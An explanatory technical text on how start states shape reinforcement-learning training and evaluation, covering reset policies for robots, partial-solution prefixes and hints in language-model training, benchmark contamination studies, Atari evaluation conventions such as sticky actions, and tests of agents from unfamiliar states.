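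Practice can be more valuable in a stage where the agent loses less often. Chen and Xie give an example with two stages, which the agent passes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. It wins 30% of games, loses 40% in the first stage and loses 30% in the second, so the failure-driven rule would favour the first. But raising the probability of passing the first stage by 0.1 would increase the win rate to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, while the same improvement in the second would increase it to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A better rule would also account for how quickly practice improves the agent's chance of passing each stage.

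### Robots without resets

A physical robot cannot restore a saved state, but it can learn a second policy that returns it to a useful starting state. *Leave no Trace* trained such a policy to return to the task's own starting states. MEDAL, the method in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trains it to return to the states along a demonstration, some of which are close to the goal.

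A preliminary experiment tested whether an optimal policy's states were better starts than the task's own, using a simulated task in which a gripper moves a mug to a coaster. With ordinary resets available, agents that started from the optimal policy's states learned faster. Their final performance was also nearly 18% better, even though both groups were evaluated from the task's own starts.

MEDAL alternates between two policies. The forward policy practises the task for a fixed number of steps or until it succeeds, and the backward policy then moves the robot to a new start. A classifier learns to tell the demonstration's states from those that the backward policy visits. If C(s) is the probability it gives that state s came from the demonstration, the backward policy's reward is

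−log(1 − C(s))

The reward rises from 0.69 when C(s) is 0.5 to 2.3 when C(s) is 0.9, so the backward policy learns to reach states that resemble the demonstration.

The researchers tested MEDAL on three simulated tasks with 10 to 30 demonstrations per task, counting examples of both doing and undoing the task. The environment reset only once every several hundred thousand steps. Every 10,000 steps, they scored the forward policy on ten episodes from the task's own starts and kept this data out of training. The table shows the average final return over five runs, out of a maximum of 1.

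| How the agent gets its starts | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from wherever it is | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Returns to the task's own starts | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Follows a curriculum based on its performance | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Returns to states like those in the demonstrations (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Resets every few hundred steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

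On the mug task, all four methods with a backward policy did better than ordinary resets. On the hardest task, picking up a peg and inserting it into a hole, MEDAL was the only method without frequent resets that ever succeeded, but it did far worse than the agents with frequent resets. The robot could push the peg somewhere difficult to reach, and a backward policy that cannot retrieve the peg cannot create a useful start.

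To test whether the destination mattered, the researchers trained the backward policy in the same way, but to reach the task's own starts. The forward policy learned more slowly. However, MEDAL depends on demonstrations. The researchers also suggest that applications with safety requirements would need extra constraints to keep the robot near familiar states.

Some newer systems use a fixed program or a second robot instead of learning a return policy. *ReBound* (2026) trains a vehicle to drive fast and gives control to a fixed planning program after a collision. The learned policy resumes control once the vehicle has gone a set number of steps without another collision. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes an earlier system, Robot-Trains-Robot, in which a second robot resets a humanoid.

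In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent resets a robot by calling ready-made movement skills. For tasks with delicate contact, these skills put the robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as inserting a pin or seating a graphics card. This concentrates practice on the difficult movement, but episodes that begin there give the policy no practice at reaching that point.

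## Language models trained from partial solutions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is all the text so far, an action is the next token, and each transition adds that token to the text. The start distribution is the set of prompts. In most work on reasoning, a prompt is a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

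A language model is easy to reset because a designer can put it into any state by feeding it the corresponding text, even text it would almost never write itself. The text also contains the whole history of the episode, so a model restarted halfway through a solution can read all the earlier steps, whereas an agent restarted halfway through a maze may lack the memory it needs. A prompt that includes part of a correct solution is therefore an exploratory start, while evaluation still begins from the problem alone.

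### Problems that give no learning signal

Many of these studies use GRPO, a policy gradient algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes, when each succeeds with probability p:

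1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.1 and less than 1% for p = 0.001. Problems that a model almost never solves are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used training set, and the model solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

Starting from part of a correct solution raises p. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) start training near the end of a solution and work backwards, as in the reverse curricula for robots. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts when starting from the problem alone, but half the time if the prompt contains the first nine steps. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum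 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this idea to language models in five or six stages. Havrilla and colleagues tried a similar method that year and found negligible gains.

The steps of a real solution vary in difficulty. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on five problems as they lengthened the prefix, the part of the solution included in the prompt. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then rose sharply. *KnowRL* (2026) reports similar jumps, so what a prefix contains can matter more than its length.

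### Training with prefixes and testing without them

AdaBack, a method from Amani and colleagues, adjusts the prefix separately for each problem. It reveals a random fraction of the written solution, then reveals more the next time if the model's average reward is below a threshold and less otherwise. A small share of episodes start from the problem alone.

The first test of AdaBack used an artificial task in which a random answer is correct about once in 65,000 attempts. A Llama model with one billion parameters learned the task in under 700 iterations. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned only the small reward for a correctly formatted answer, even after it had practised imitating solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, AdaBack reached 39.2%, against 7.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 36.7% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The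 second comparison is fairer because both methods used the written solutions. AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could already solve nearly all the training problems.

Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. Their method, POPE, trains on equal numbers of problems with and without a prefix, and instructs the model to build on the prefix. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without any prefix. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests.

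| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with and without prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, with and without prefixes, plus 1,000 easy ones | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

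The models trained on the hard problems, so only the contest columns measure performance on new problems. Prefixes improved performance on the hard problems most when the training set also contained many easy ones. Without prefixes, training mainly improved performance on problems where the model was already earning rewards. On AIME, though, adding prefixes to training that included easy problems raised the score by only 0.1 points. Training the model to imitate the full human solutions did much worse, lowering its AIME score to 33.9%.

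Setlur and colleagues took prefixes from the model's own correct solutions. They selected 1,000 problems that a Llama model with eight billion parameters had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained on the 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 original problems. For the same total computation, including the search for solutions, final accuracy on the original problems without prefixes was 45 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

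Prefixes from a Qwen model worked about as well for the Llama model as its own prefixes did. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) found that even prefixes from a weaker model, Gemma-2-2B, improved larger Qwen models on six reasoning benchmarks.

### How the skill transfers to the bare problem

Setlur and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, any policy that maximises the combined score on prefixed and bare problems also maximises the score on the bare problems. All the prefixes must come from correct solutions, and the model must be able to represent a single policy that would produce all those solutions. That policy succeeds from every prefix and every bare problem, so no policy can maximise the combined score without also maximising the score on the bare problems. These conditions resemble Kakade and Langford's premise that the learner can represent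 one policy that is optimal from every start.

The proof depends on including the bare problems. If every episode began with a prefix, a model could learn to finish solutions perfectly without learning to begin them. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, accuracy on the bare problems still improved. The gains appeared first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. They call this back-generalisation. It was slower when all the prefixes were very long, but still produced a measurable gain after 800 training steps. A policy with a separate table entry for each state could not improve in states it never visited, so the transfer must come from parameters that the network shares between states.

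The model did not simply memorise the prefix's approach. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did about 90% of the model's continuations at first. During training, that theorem became less common and Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations, became more common. The model's answers to the problem without a prefix changed in the same way.

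Qu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on backtracking. Models that reason at length often recheck earlier steps, so a model that starts from a prefix can return to ideas near the beginning of the problem. Without the prefix, it then needs to reach only one of those ideas on its own. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. It solved more problems with prefixes but did worse without them, as the explanation predicts. A high score with prefixes was therefore a poor predictor of the score without them.

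The prefix also has to be relevant. Setlur and colleagues trained a model to solve one problem while the prompt contained a different problem and its solution. When the two problems used the same strategy, the trained model solved the problem it had trained on within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after training on that problem alone. It also solved the other problem, which it had never practised, 60% of the time. Unrelated problems did not produce these gains.

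### Hints that help only while they are present

Xia and colleagues measure how much a success depends on a hint. For each correct solution that the model writes with the hint, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the hint and its probability without. Let ρ be the average of these logarithms, p_h the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it. Then

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

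If the model succeeds half the time with the hint, and the hint typically makes its correct solutions five times as likely, it must succeed at least 10% of the time without the hint. The inequality also means that a hint with a low ρ cannot greatly raise the success rate on a very hard problem. Raising it from 0.1% to 50% requires e^ρ to be at least 500. The inequality describes the model at one moment and does not predict the effect of further training.

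Xia and colleagues nevertheless found ρ useful for choosing hints. They trained a second model to write hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures, with a penalty for high reliance. This favoured general suggestions, such as trying to factor an expression, over hints that give the factors. The table shows the average accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
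|---|---|---|
| No hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints without the penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Hints with the penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Each training step with the full method took 3.8 times as long as ordinary GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model. The comparison with no hints therefore does not control for computation.

Training with hints can also lower a model's score when it is tested without them. In *Teach to Learn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with hints that the model generated from reference solutions, then tested it without hints on nine mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 45.0% when hinted attempts kept the same weight throughout training, compared with 47.6% when it was trained without hints. It averaged 53.8% when the weight of hinted attempts fell as the model began to solve more problems unaided.

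Updates from hinted and unhinted attempts often pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so improving one did little for the other. But a constant share of assisted starts is not always harmful, since Qu et al. and Setlur et al. both improved the unaided score while training on a fixed mixture of problems with and without prefixes.

### Training on the test problems

A benchmark normally has a training split, which developers may use, and a test split of different problems. A good score on the test split is supposed to show that the model can handle new problems. In October 2025, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined this assumption by training some models directly on the test split. They call such a model an oracle and define the Oracle Performance Gap as

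(oracle's test score − ordinary model's test score)/(oracle's test score)

where the ordinary model trained on the training split. The table shows their results with GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler consists of contest mathematics, and HeadQA of questions from Spanish medical examinations.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
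| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

A smaller Qwen model gave similar gaps. Another training algorithm, a Llama model and three tests outside mathematics did too, with gaps of at most about 1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from fitting familiar patterns.

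The gap alone does not establish this. The two splits are samples from the same pool, so a model that had learned the underlying skill would also show a small gap. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models trained on half of a MATH test set, without the answers, scored almost the same on both halves. That experiment was a check for overfitting, and the researchers treated the similar scores as evidence against it.

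The gap will also be small if training changes little. The MATH oracle still failed 26% of the problems it had trained on, so it was far from memorising the answers. The gain on HeadQA seems much larger, but the untrained scores for both model sizes match, to two decimal places, those reported for models that imitated the test answers. One of the two sets of scores may be a copying error.

Imitation produced much larger gaps, such as 35% on MATH for the 7B model. But even the model that imitated the test answers scored 64.2%, below the untrained model's 68.8%. This form of imitation damaged the model, so the contrast with reinforcement learning is hard to interpret.

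### Stress tests and contaminated benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that might not be visible in the usual scores. They trained five versions of the 7B model, each on one level of difficulty. Average scores across all levels were between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest problems, the version trained on the easiest level scored 52% and the version trained on the hardest scored 64%, but the latter had trained on those same problems. On a separate test set, the two scored 50% and 52.5%. The gap on that set was larger for the smaller model, at 32.5% against 47.5%.

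In another test, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested them on five groups of problems with increasingly different subject matter. Compared with its untrained version, the 7B model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller model gained 2.25 points on the most similar group and lost 3.75 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so these losses amount to two or three problems. The steady decline across the five groups is better evidence that the benefit was narrow.

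The last test changed a rule in each problem, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7B model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. Chen and colleagues call this evidence of recitation instead of reasoning. In their examples the models do apply the usual rule, but overall both models followed the new rule correctly in more than a third of cases. Without scores for the untrained models on the altered problems, the result does not show whether reinforcement learning made this weakness better or worse.

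The choice of Qwen2.5 creates another problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* warns that conclusions about these models may be unreliable when the benchmark's problems were in their original training data. Chen and colleagues argue that leakage cannot explain their result because the models did better after reinforcement learning than before it. But this does not rule out leakage, since further training could make a model better at recalling answers it had already seen.

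*Reasoning or Memorization?* also gives evidence that reinforcement learning can produce real gains. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, requiring long calculations, that the models could not have seen before. Training with accurate rewards improved the models beyond what they could do before, while random or incorrect rewards did not. Memorized answers cannot explain that improvement, although long calculations test a much narrower skill than contest mathematics.

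## What a score from a fixed start measures

When every evaluation episode begins in the same state s_0, an agent's score estimates V_π(s_0), the value of its policy π from that state. More episodes make the estimate more accurate, unless the policy and the environment are both deterministic, in which case every episode is identical and repeating it adds no information.

V_π(s_0) depends only on how the policy acts in the states it visits from s_0, which are the states with positive weight in the visitation distribution. Two policies that act identically in those states have the same value from s_0, even if they act differently everywhere else.

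### Four meanings of a score

Researchers use such scores as evidence about four different quantities:

- Final performance is the return of one finished policy from the evaluation starts.
- Online return is what the agent earns during training, while it still explores and its policy still changes.
- Algorithm performance is the average final performance over many training runs, each with different random choices.
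- Competence is how well a policy does from each of a stated set of states.

Two policies can score the same from a fixed start but differently from other starts. Take a grid of 5 × 5 squares, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the top right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, without discounting, so the average return is the success rate. The "full" policy moves up or right towards the goal from every square. The "one-path" policy follows a shortest path of eight moves, right along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side. On the other 16 squares it always moves left, so it gets stuck against the left wall.

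Both policies succeed every time from the start, but the one-path policy succeeds from only 8 of the 24 non-goal squares. If each of its eight moves had a 10% chance of landing the agent on one of the other 16 squares, the one-path policy would reach the goal with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. The full policy would continue towards the goal from wherever the agent landed.

| Test | Full policy | One-path policy |
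|---|---|---|
| From the start, no disturbances | 100% | 100% |
| From each of the 24 squares equally often | 100% | 33% |
| From the start, with a 10% chance of a disturbance at each move | 100% | 43% |

If the disturbances are the agent's own exploratory actions, which it stops taking after training, the one-path agent succeeds 43% of the time during training and 100% afterwards. Its online return and its final performance are both correct measurements, but only the online return includes the effect of exploration.

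Both numbers describe a single agent, not the algorithm that produced it. If seven out of ten training runs produce an agent that always reaches the goal, and the other three produce one that never does, the algorithm's average score is 70%, although no agent succeeds 70% of the time. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and an agent to an individual rat. When they trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, the average final return was about −425, but the most common was about −450, and some agents achieved about −250.

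### Which policy gets the score

A training run produces many successive policies, so researchers also have to decide which to score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes several conventions for Atari games. Some researchers score the last policy. Others, including DQN's developers, test the policy regularly during training and report the best policy's score.

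Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates performance. If 20 saved policies all have a true success rate of 50%, and each plays 100 test episodes, the highest score will be about 59% on average. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias, but the new score still doesn't show whether performance was unstable during training. In the game Centipede, one algorithm that Machado and colleagues tested reached a high score early and then lost most of it, so reporting only its best policy would hide the drop.

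They recommend reporting the average return of the last 100 training episodes at several points during training. This measure requires the agent to perform well while it learns, which suits their goal of agents that keep improving with experience. It is less suitable for a designer who will switch off exploration and use a fixed policy. In the grid, the one-path agent would score 43%, although its policy would succeed every time with exploration off.

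### Atari games and memorised actions

The difference between the two grid policies became a practical problem in Atari research. The games are deterministic, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for Atari experiments, originally started a given game in the same state every time. An agent could therefore get a high score by repeating a fixed sequence of actions without responding to the screen.

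Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It needs to try each action in a given situation only once to learn the result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

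DQN's developers added a random number of idle actions, or no-ops, to the start of each episode, but this is only a partial remedy. The no-ops have little effect in some games and none in Freeway. The game is still deterministic after the no-ops, so a program could memorise a separate sequence of actions for each of the 31 possible starts.

### Starts from human play

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan et al., 2015) measured how well agents handle states they may not have trained on. It took 100 random starting states per game from a human professional's play, ran the agent from each, and counted only the points the agent earned itself. It tested DQN and the paper's own system, Gorila, which trains a version of DQN using 100 copies of the game in parallel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015)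 used the same kind of test for Double DQN, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions.

The table shows median scores over 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional human player scores 100%.

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |

DQN and Gorila score almost the same from no-op starts, but Gorila is about 30 percentage points ahead from human starts. Nair and colleagues suggest that its 100 parallel copies exposed it to more states during training.

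The change was much larger in some games. DQN's score fell from 3,069 to 570 in Alien and from 6,012 to 125 in Asterix, where random play scored 165 from the same human starts. From human starts, DQN did worse than random play in seven of the 49 games, compared with none from no-op starts.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil et al., 2017), which introduced an agent combining six improvements to DQN, treats the gap between an agent's scores from no-op starts and human starts as a sign of how far it has overfitted to its own trajectories. But the gap has other causes. A human start may be a harder position, or one from which fewer points remain. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over late in the game. The time limits also differed. Episodes with no-op starts were limited to 5 minutes, and those with human starts to 30 minutes, including the time the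 human had already played.

The percentage scale also changes between the two kinds of start. In Assault, DQN scored 3,359 points from no-op starts and 3,332 from human starts, but its percentage rose from 246% to 685%, mainly because the human player's score fell from 1,496 to 629. The comparisons with random play are more convincing because the random agent began from the same states.

### Sticky actions

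Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, to add randomness throughout the game instead of only at its beginning. At the standard setting, these repeats delay a new action by at least one frame 25% of the time and by at least two frames about 6% of the time.

An agent can respond during the delay. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can jump off the edge with a wrong move. An agent can avoid this by choosing to do nothing just before it reaches the edge, since the previous action will probably not continue for long. Replacing its actions with random ones would be more disruptive, because a single random move at the edge could make the agent lose a life.

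The table shows average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training. Sarsa(λ) used hand-designed features to describe the screen.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
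| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the highest scores in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but the lowest scores in every game when sticky actions were used. The scores of the two learning algorithms changed much less, although Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in those two games.

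These agents also trained with sticky actions, so DQN's results show that it can learn a robust policy when its training includes disturbances, but not that a DQN agent trained on the deterministic game would cope with disturbances absent from its training. Salimans and Chen trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions, and it lost most of its score when they tested it with sticky actions.

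The remedies test different abilities:

| Method | What it tests | Can memorised sequences still work? |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | Small changes in timing at the beginning | Yes, with one sequence per start |
| Human starts | Play from positions that the agent may never have reached | Yes, if the program can practise from the same starts |
| Sticky actions | Responses to small disturbances throughout the game | Hardly ever |

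Sticky actions mostly take the agent to states close to its usual route. They would expose the one-path policy in the grid, but an agent could cope well with them and still do badly when started from the middle of a human's game.

### Other rules that change the score

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retrained Rainbow under rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. Its median score was 2.61% on a scale where 100% is the human world record, down from 4.20% in the original results. That drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under identical rules. Sticky actions may not have caused it, because the new rules also gave the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game and stopped ending training episodes when it lost a life. Most games had only one training run.

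The score also depends on the time limit. In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never loses, so its score after 30 minutes is about six times its score after 5. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow's average rose from 17.1% to 24.5% of the world record, but its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. They recommend ending an episode only when the game is over or the agent has gone 5 minutes without a reward. Their protocol always uses the same start state and relies on sticky actions for variety.

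Researchers still use different combinations of these rules. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (June 2026) used sticky actions in training and evaluation, with all 18 joystick actions. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combined sticky actions with up to 30 no-ops, as did *VS-Bench* (2025) when testing vision-language models on Pong. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) used no-op starts for training and testing. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), researchers still often report the best saved policy, and most who use sticky actions still make learning easier by removing joystick actions that have no effect in a particular game.

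*AtariBench* (November 2026) scores vision-language models on 30 seconds of play in each of 20 games, with sticky actions turned off to remove randomness. Memorised action sequences are less of a concern for a model that has not practised these games, but they would become a greater concern if developers trained models on the benchmark.

### Memorisation that random starts do not reveal

An agent can respond sensibly to disturbances and still depend on memorised information. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in small mazes containing objects with positive and negative rewards. The highest possible total reward in each maze was 2.1. They varied the number of training mazes and tested the agents on new mazes. The table shows results for the simplest type of maze.

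| Training mazes | Reward in training mazes | Reward in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Every agent scored perfectly on the mazes it had practised, so those scores could not show whether an agent had learned the general task or only ten mazes.

To confirm that the agents could memorise, Zhang and colleagues made each object in the training mazes good or bad at random. An object's appearance then gave no information about its reward, so the agents had to memorise which objects to collect in each maze. They still scored 2.1 after training on 100 such mazes and about 2.0 after 1,000.

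They then checked whether random starts or sticky actions would expose the memorisation. They took agents trained without either and tested them in the training mazes with random starts, sticky actions, or both. The overfitted agents still scored highly. Using the same techniques during training improved results in new mazes a little, but did not stop the agents from memorising the training mazes.

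These agents had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. They could find their way from many squares, but only in familiar mazes. Starting from a random square changes the agent's position but not the maze's layout or rewards, so it does not test whether the agent has memorised them. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping some mazes out of training, even if the environment is already random.

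In a concurrent study, new starts did reveal overfitting. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, used separate random seeds for training and testing. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, including the start state. In Thrower, the simulated ball-throwing task, each seed also gave the goal a new position. Agents trained on one seed averaged a return of −101 on 100 new seeds, compared with −53 for agents trained on five seeds and −50 for those trained on 100. When agents had to hit the correct one of five goals, they overfitted even with 100 training seeds.

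Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tested Thrower agents from a wider range of starts by multiplying the numbers that describe the initial state. A factor of 20 made little difference to agents trained on 100 seeds. A factor of 100 lowered their average return from −50 to −59, and lowered the average return of agents trained on ten seeds from −54 to −71.

The two studies are consistent because a new start in Thrower changed the goal that an agent could have memorised, whereas starting on a new square in a familiar maze left the maze unchanged.

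### How many runs a comparison needs

Even a well-chosen test gives different results for agents from different training runs. Jordan and colleagues, who also ran the four-room experiment, studied how many runs researchers need to compare algorithms. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small standard environments and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew small samples from these results, as if each sample were a separate study, and calculated 95% confidence intervals for each algorithm's overall score.

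Jordan and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs to estimate how much the average could vary. These intervals should miss the true value at most 5% of the time. Meeting that limit required at least 10, 50 or 100 runs of each algorithm on each environment, depending on how the overall score weighted the environments and the algorithms used for comparison. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on such intervals with fewer than 100 runs, but widely cited papers often use one, three or five.

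In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN's runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation problem, ended very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these failures is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A researcher who saw no failures in ten runs would overestimate the average and underestimate how much the agents vary. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately here.

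A reliable interval can still be too wide to rank algorithms. In Jordan and colleagues' experiment, 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment gave intervals with an average width between 0.15 and 0.18, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless it was clearly ahead. Comparing fewer algorithms or using more environments sometimes helped.

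Training an agent many times takes a lot of computing time in large environments. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a year on one graphics processor to train an agent once on each of 61 Atari games. At that speed, 100 runs per game would take about a century.

More training runs give a more accurate estimate of an algorithm's average score from the chosen starts, but they don't show how its agents perform from other starts. If 1,000 runs in the 5 × 5 grid all produced the one-path policy, every agent would score 100% from the fixed start and fail from the same 16 squares. Testing a single agent from all 24 squares would reveal those failures, but it would not show whether another training run would produce the same policy.

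## Testing trained agents from other states

Testing an agent from every possible state works in a 5 × 5 grid but not in most games or robot simulations, so researchers have to choose which states to try. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states of an environment into three groups:

- Visited states are those that the trained policy is likely to enter from its usual start.
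- Reachable but unvisited states are those that some other policy could enter from the same start.
- Unreachable states are valid situations that no policy could bring about from that start.

In the grid, the one-path policy visits nine squares, and the other 16 are reachable. Moving the goal to another corner would create unreachable states, because the agent cannot move the goal. A screen of random pixels would not belong to any of the groups, because the environment's rules do not cover it.

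Unreachable states are useful as tests because they are certain to be new to the agent, provided that training used the same start distribution D as evaluation. A reachable state may have appeared in training, and an evaluator seldom knows which ones did. If the agent trained from a broader distribution μ, some of its episodes may have begun in states that are unreachable from D.

### Small changes to a video game

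Witty and colleagues tested agents on their own copy of the Atari game Amidar. The player walks along the lines of a grid, earns a reward for crossing each line segment for the first time, and loses if they touch any of the five enemies. The agents used an improved version of DQN and trained from the game's single starting state.

Witty and colleagues produced reachable states by taking positions from 100 to 900 steps into a game. Some came from games played by people, as in the Atari tests with human starts, and others from games played by different trained agents. In a third version, the agent played normally, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then resumed normal play.

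The researchers produced unreachable states by editing the board before play began. They also trained a separate agent on each kind of edit to see how well an agent could do on it. The table shows its reward as a percentage of the baseline.

| Change to the board | Reward of an agent that trained with the change |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |
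| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The original agent played badly after these edits. In one example, filling in one segment reduced its reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left the board slightly closer to completion. It did worst with filled segments and new player positions, where it mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments. The table shows that much better play was possible in both cases. When enemies were removed, however, even an agent trained with that change earned little, so a low score there is weak evidence that the original agent failed to generalise.

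The agent's value estimates failed along with its play. In the ordinary game, the estimates were off by small amounts and were too high about as often as too low. In the reachable and unreachable test states, they were consistently higher than the reward the agent received.

Broadening the set of training starts helped most. Beginning each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the agent's score from human starts and from every kind of unreachable state. Random actions lead only to reachable states, so the agent improved even on states it could not have practised. Training for longer raised the ordinary score but slightly lowered performance on the edited boards. All these results come from one game.

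### Taking over from another agent

A failure from an unfamiliar state is informative only if another policy could have succeeded there. For example, a simulated robot that is already falling may be impossible to save. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) addressed this in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* by taking test states from successful episodes of other trained agents. In their relay test, one of these other agents controls the robot first, and the agent under test takes over partway through.

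They used four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four types of algorithm, or 160 agents in all. Every agent served both as a stranger and as the agent under test. The test has four steps:

1. The stranger runs 200 episodes from the usual start.
2. The program keeps the 100 episodes with the highest returns.
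3. It samples five states from each, all early enough to leave 500 steps before the time limit.
4. The agent under test continues from each state, and fails if the robot falls within those 500 steps.

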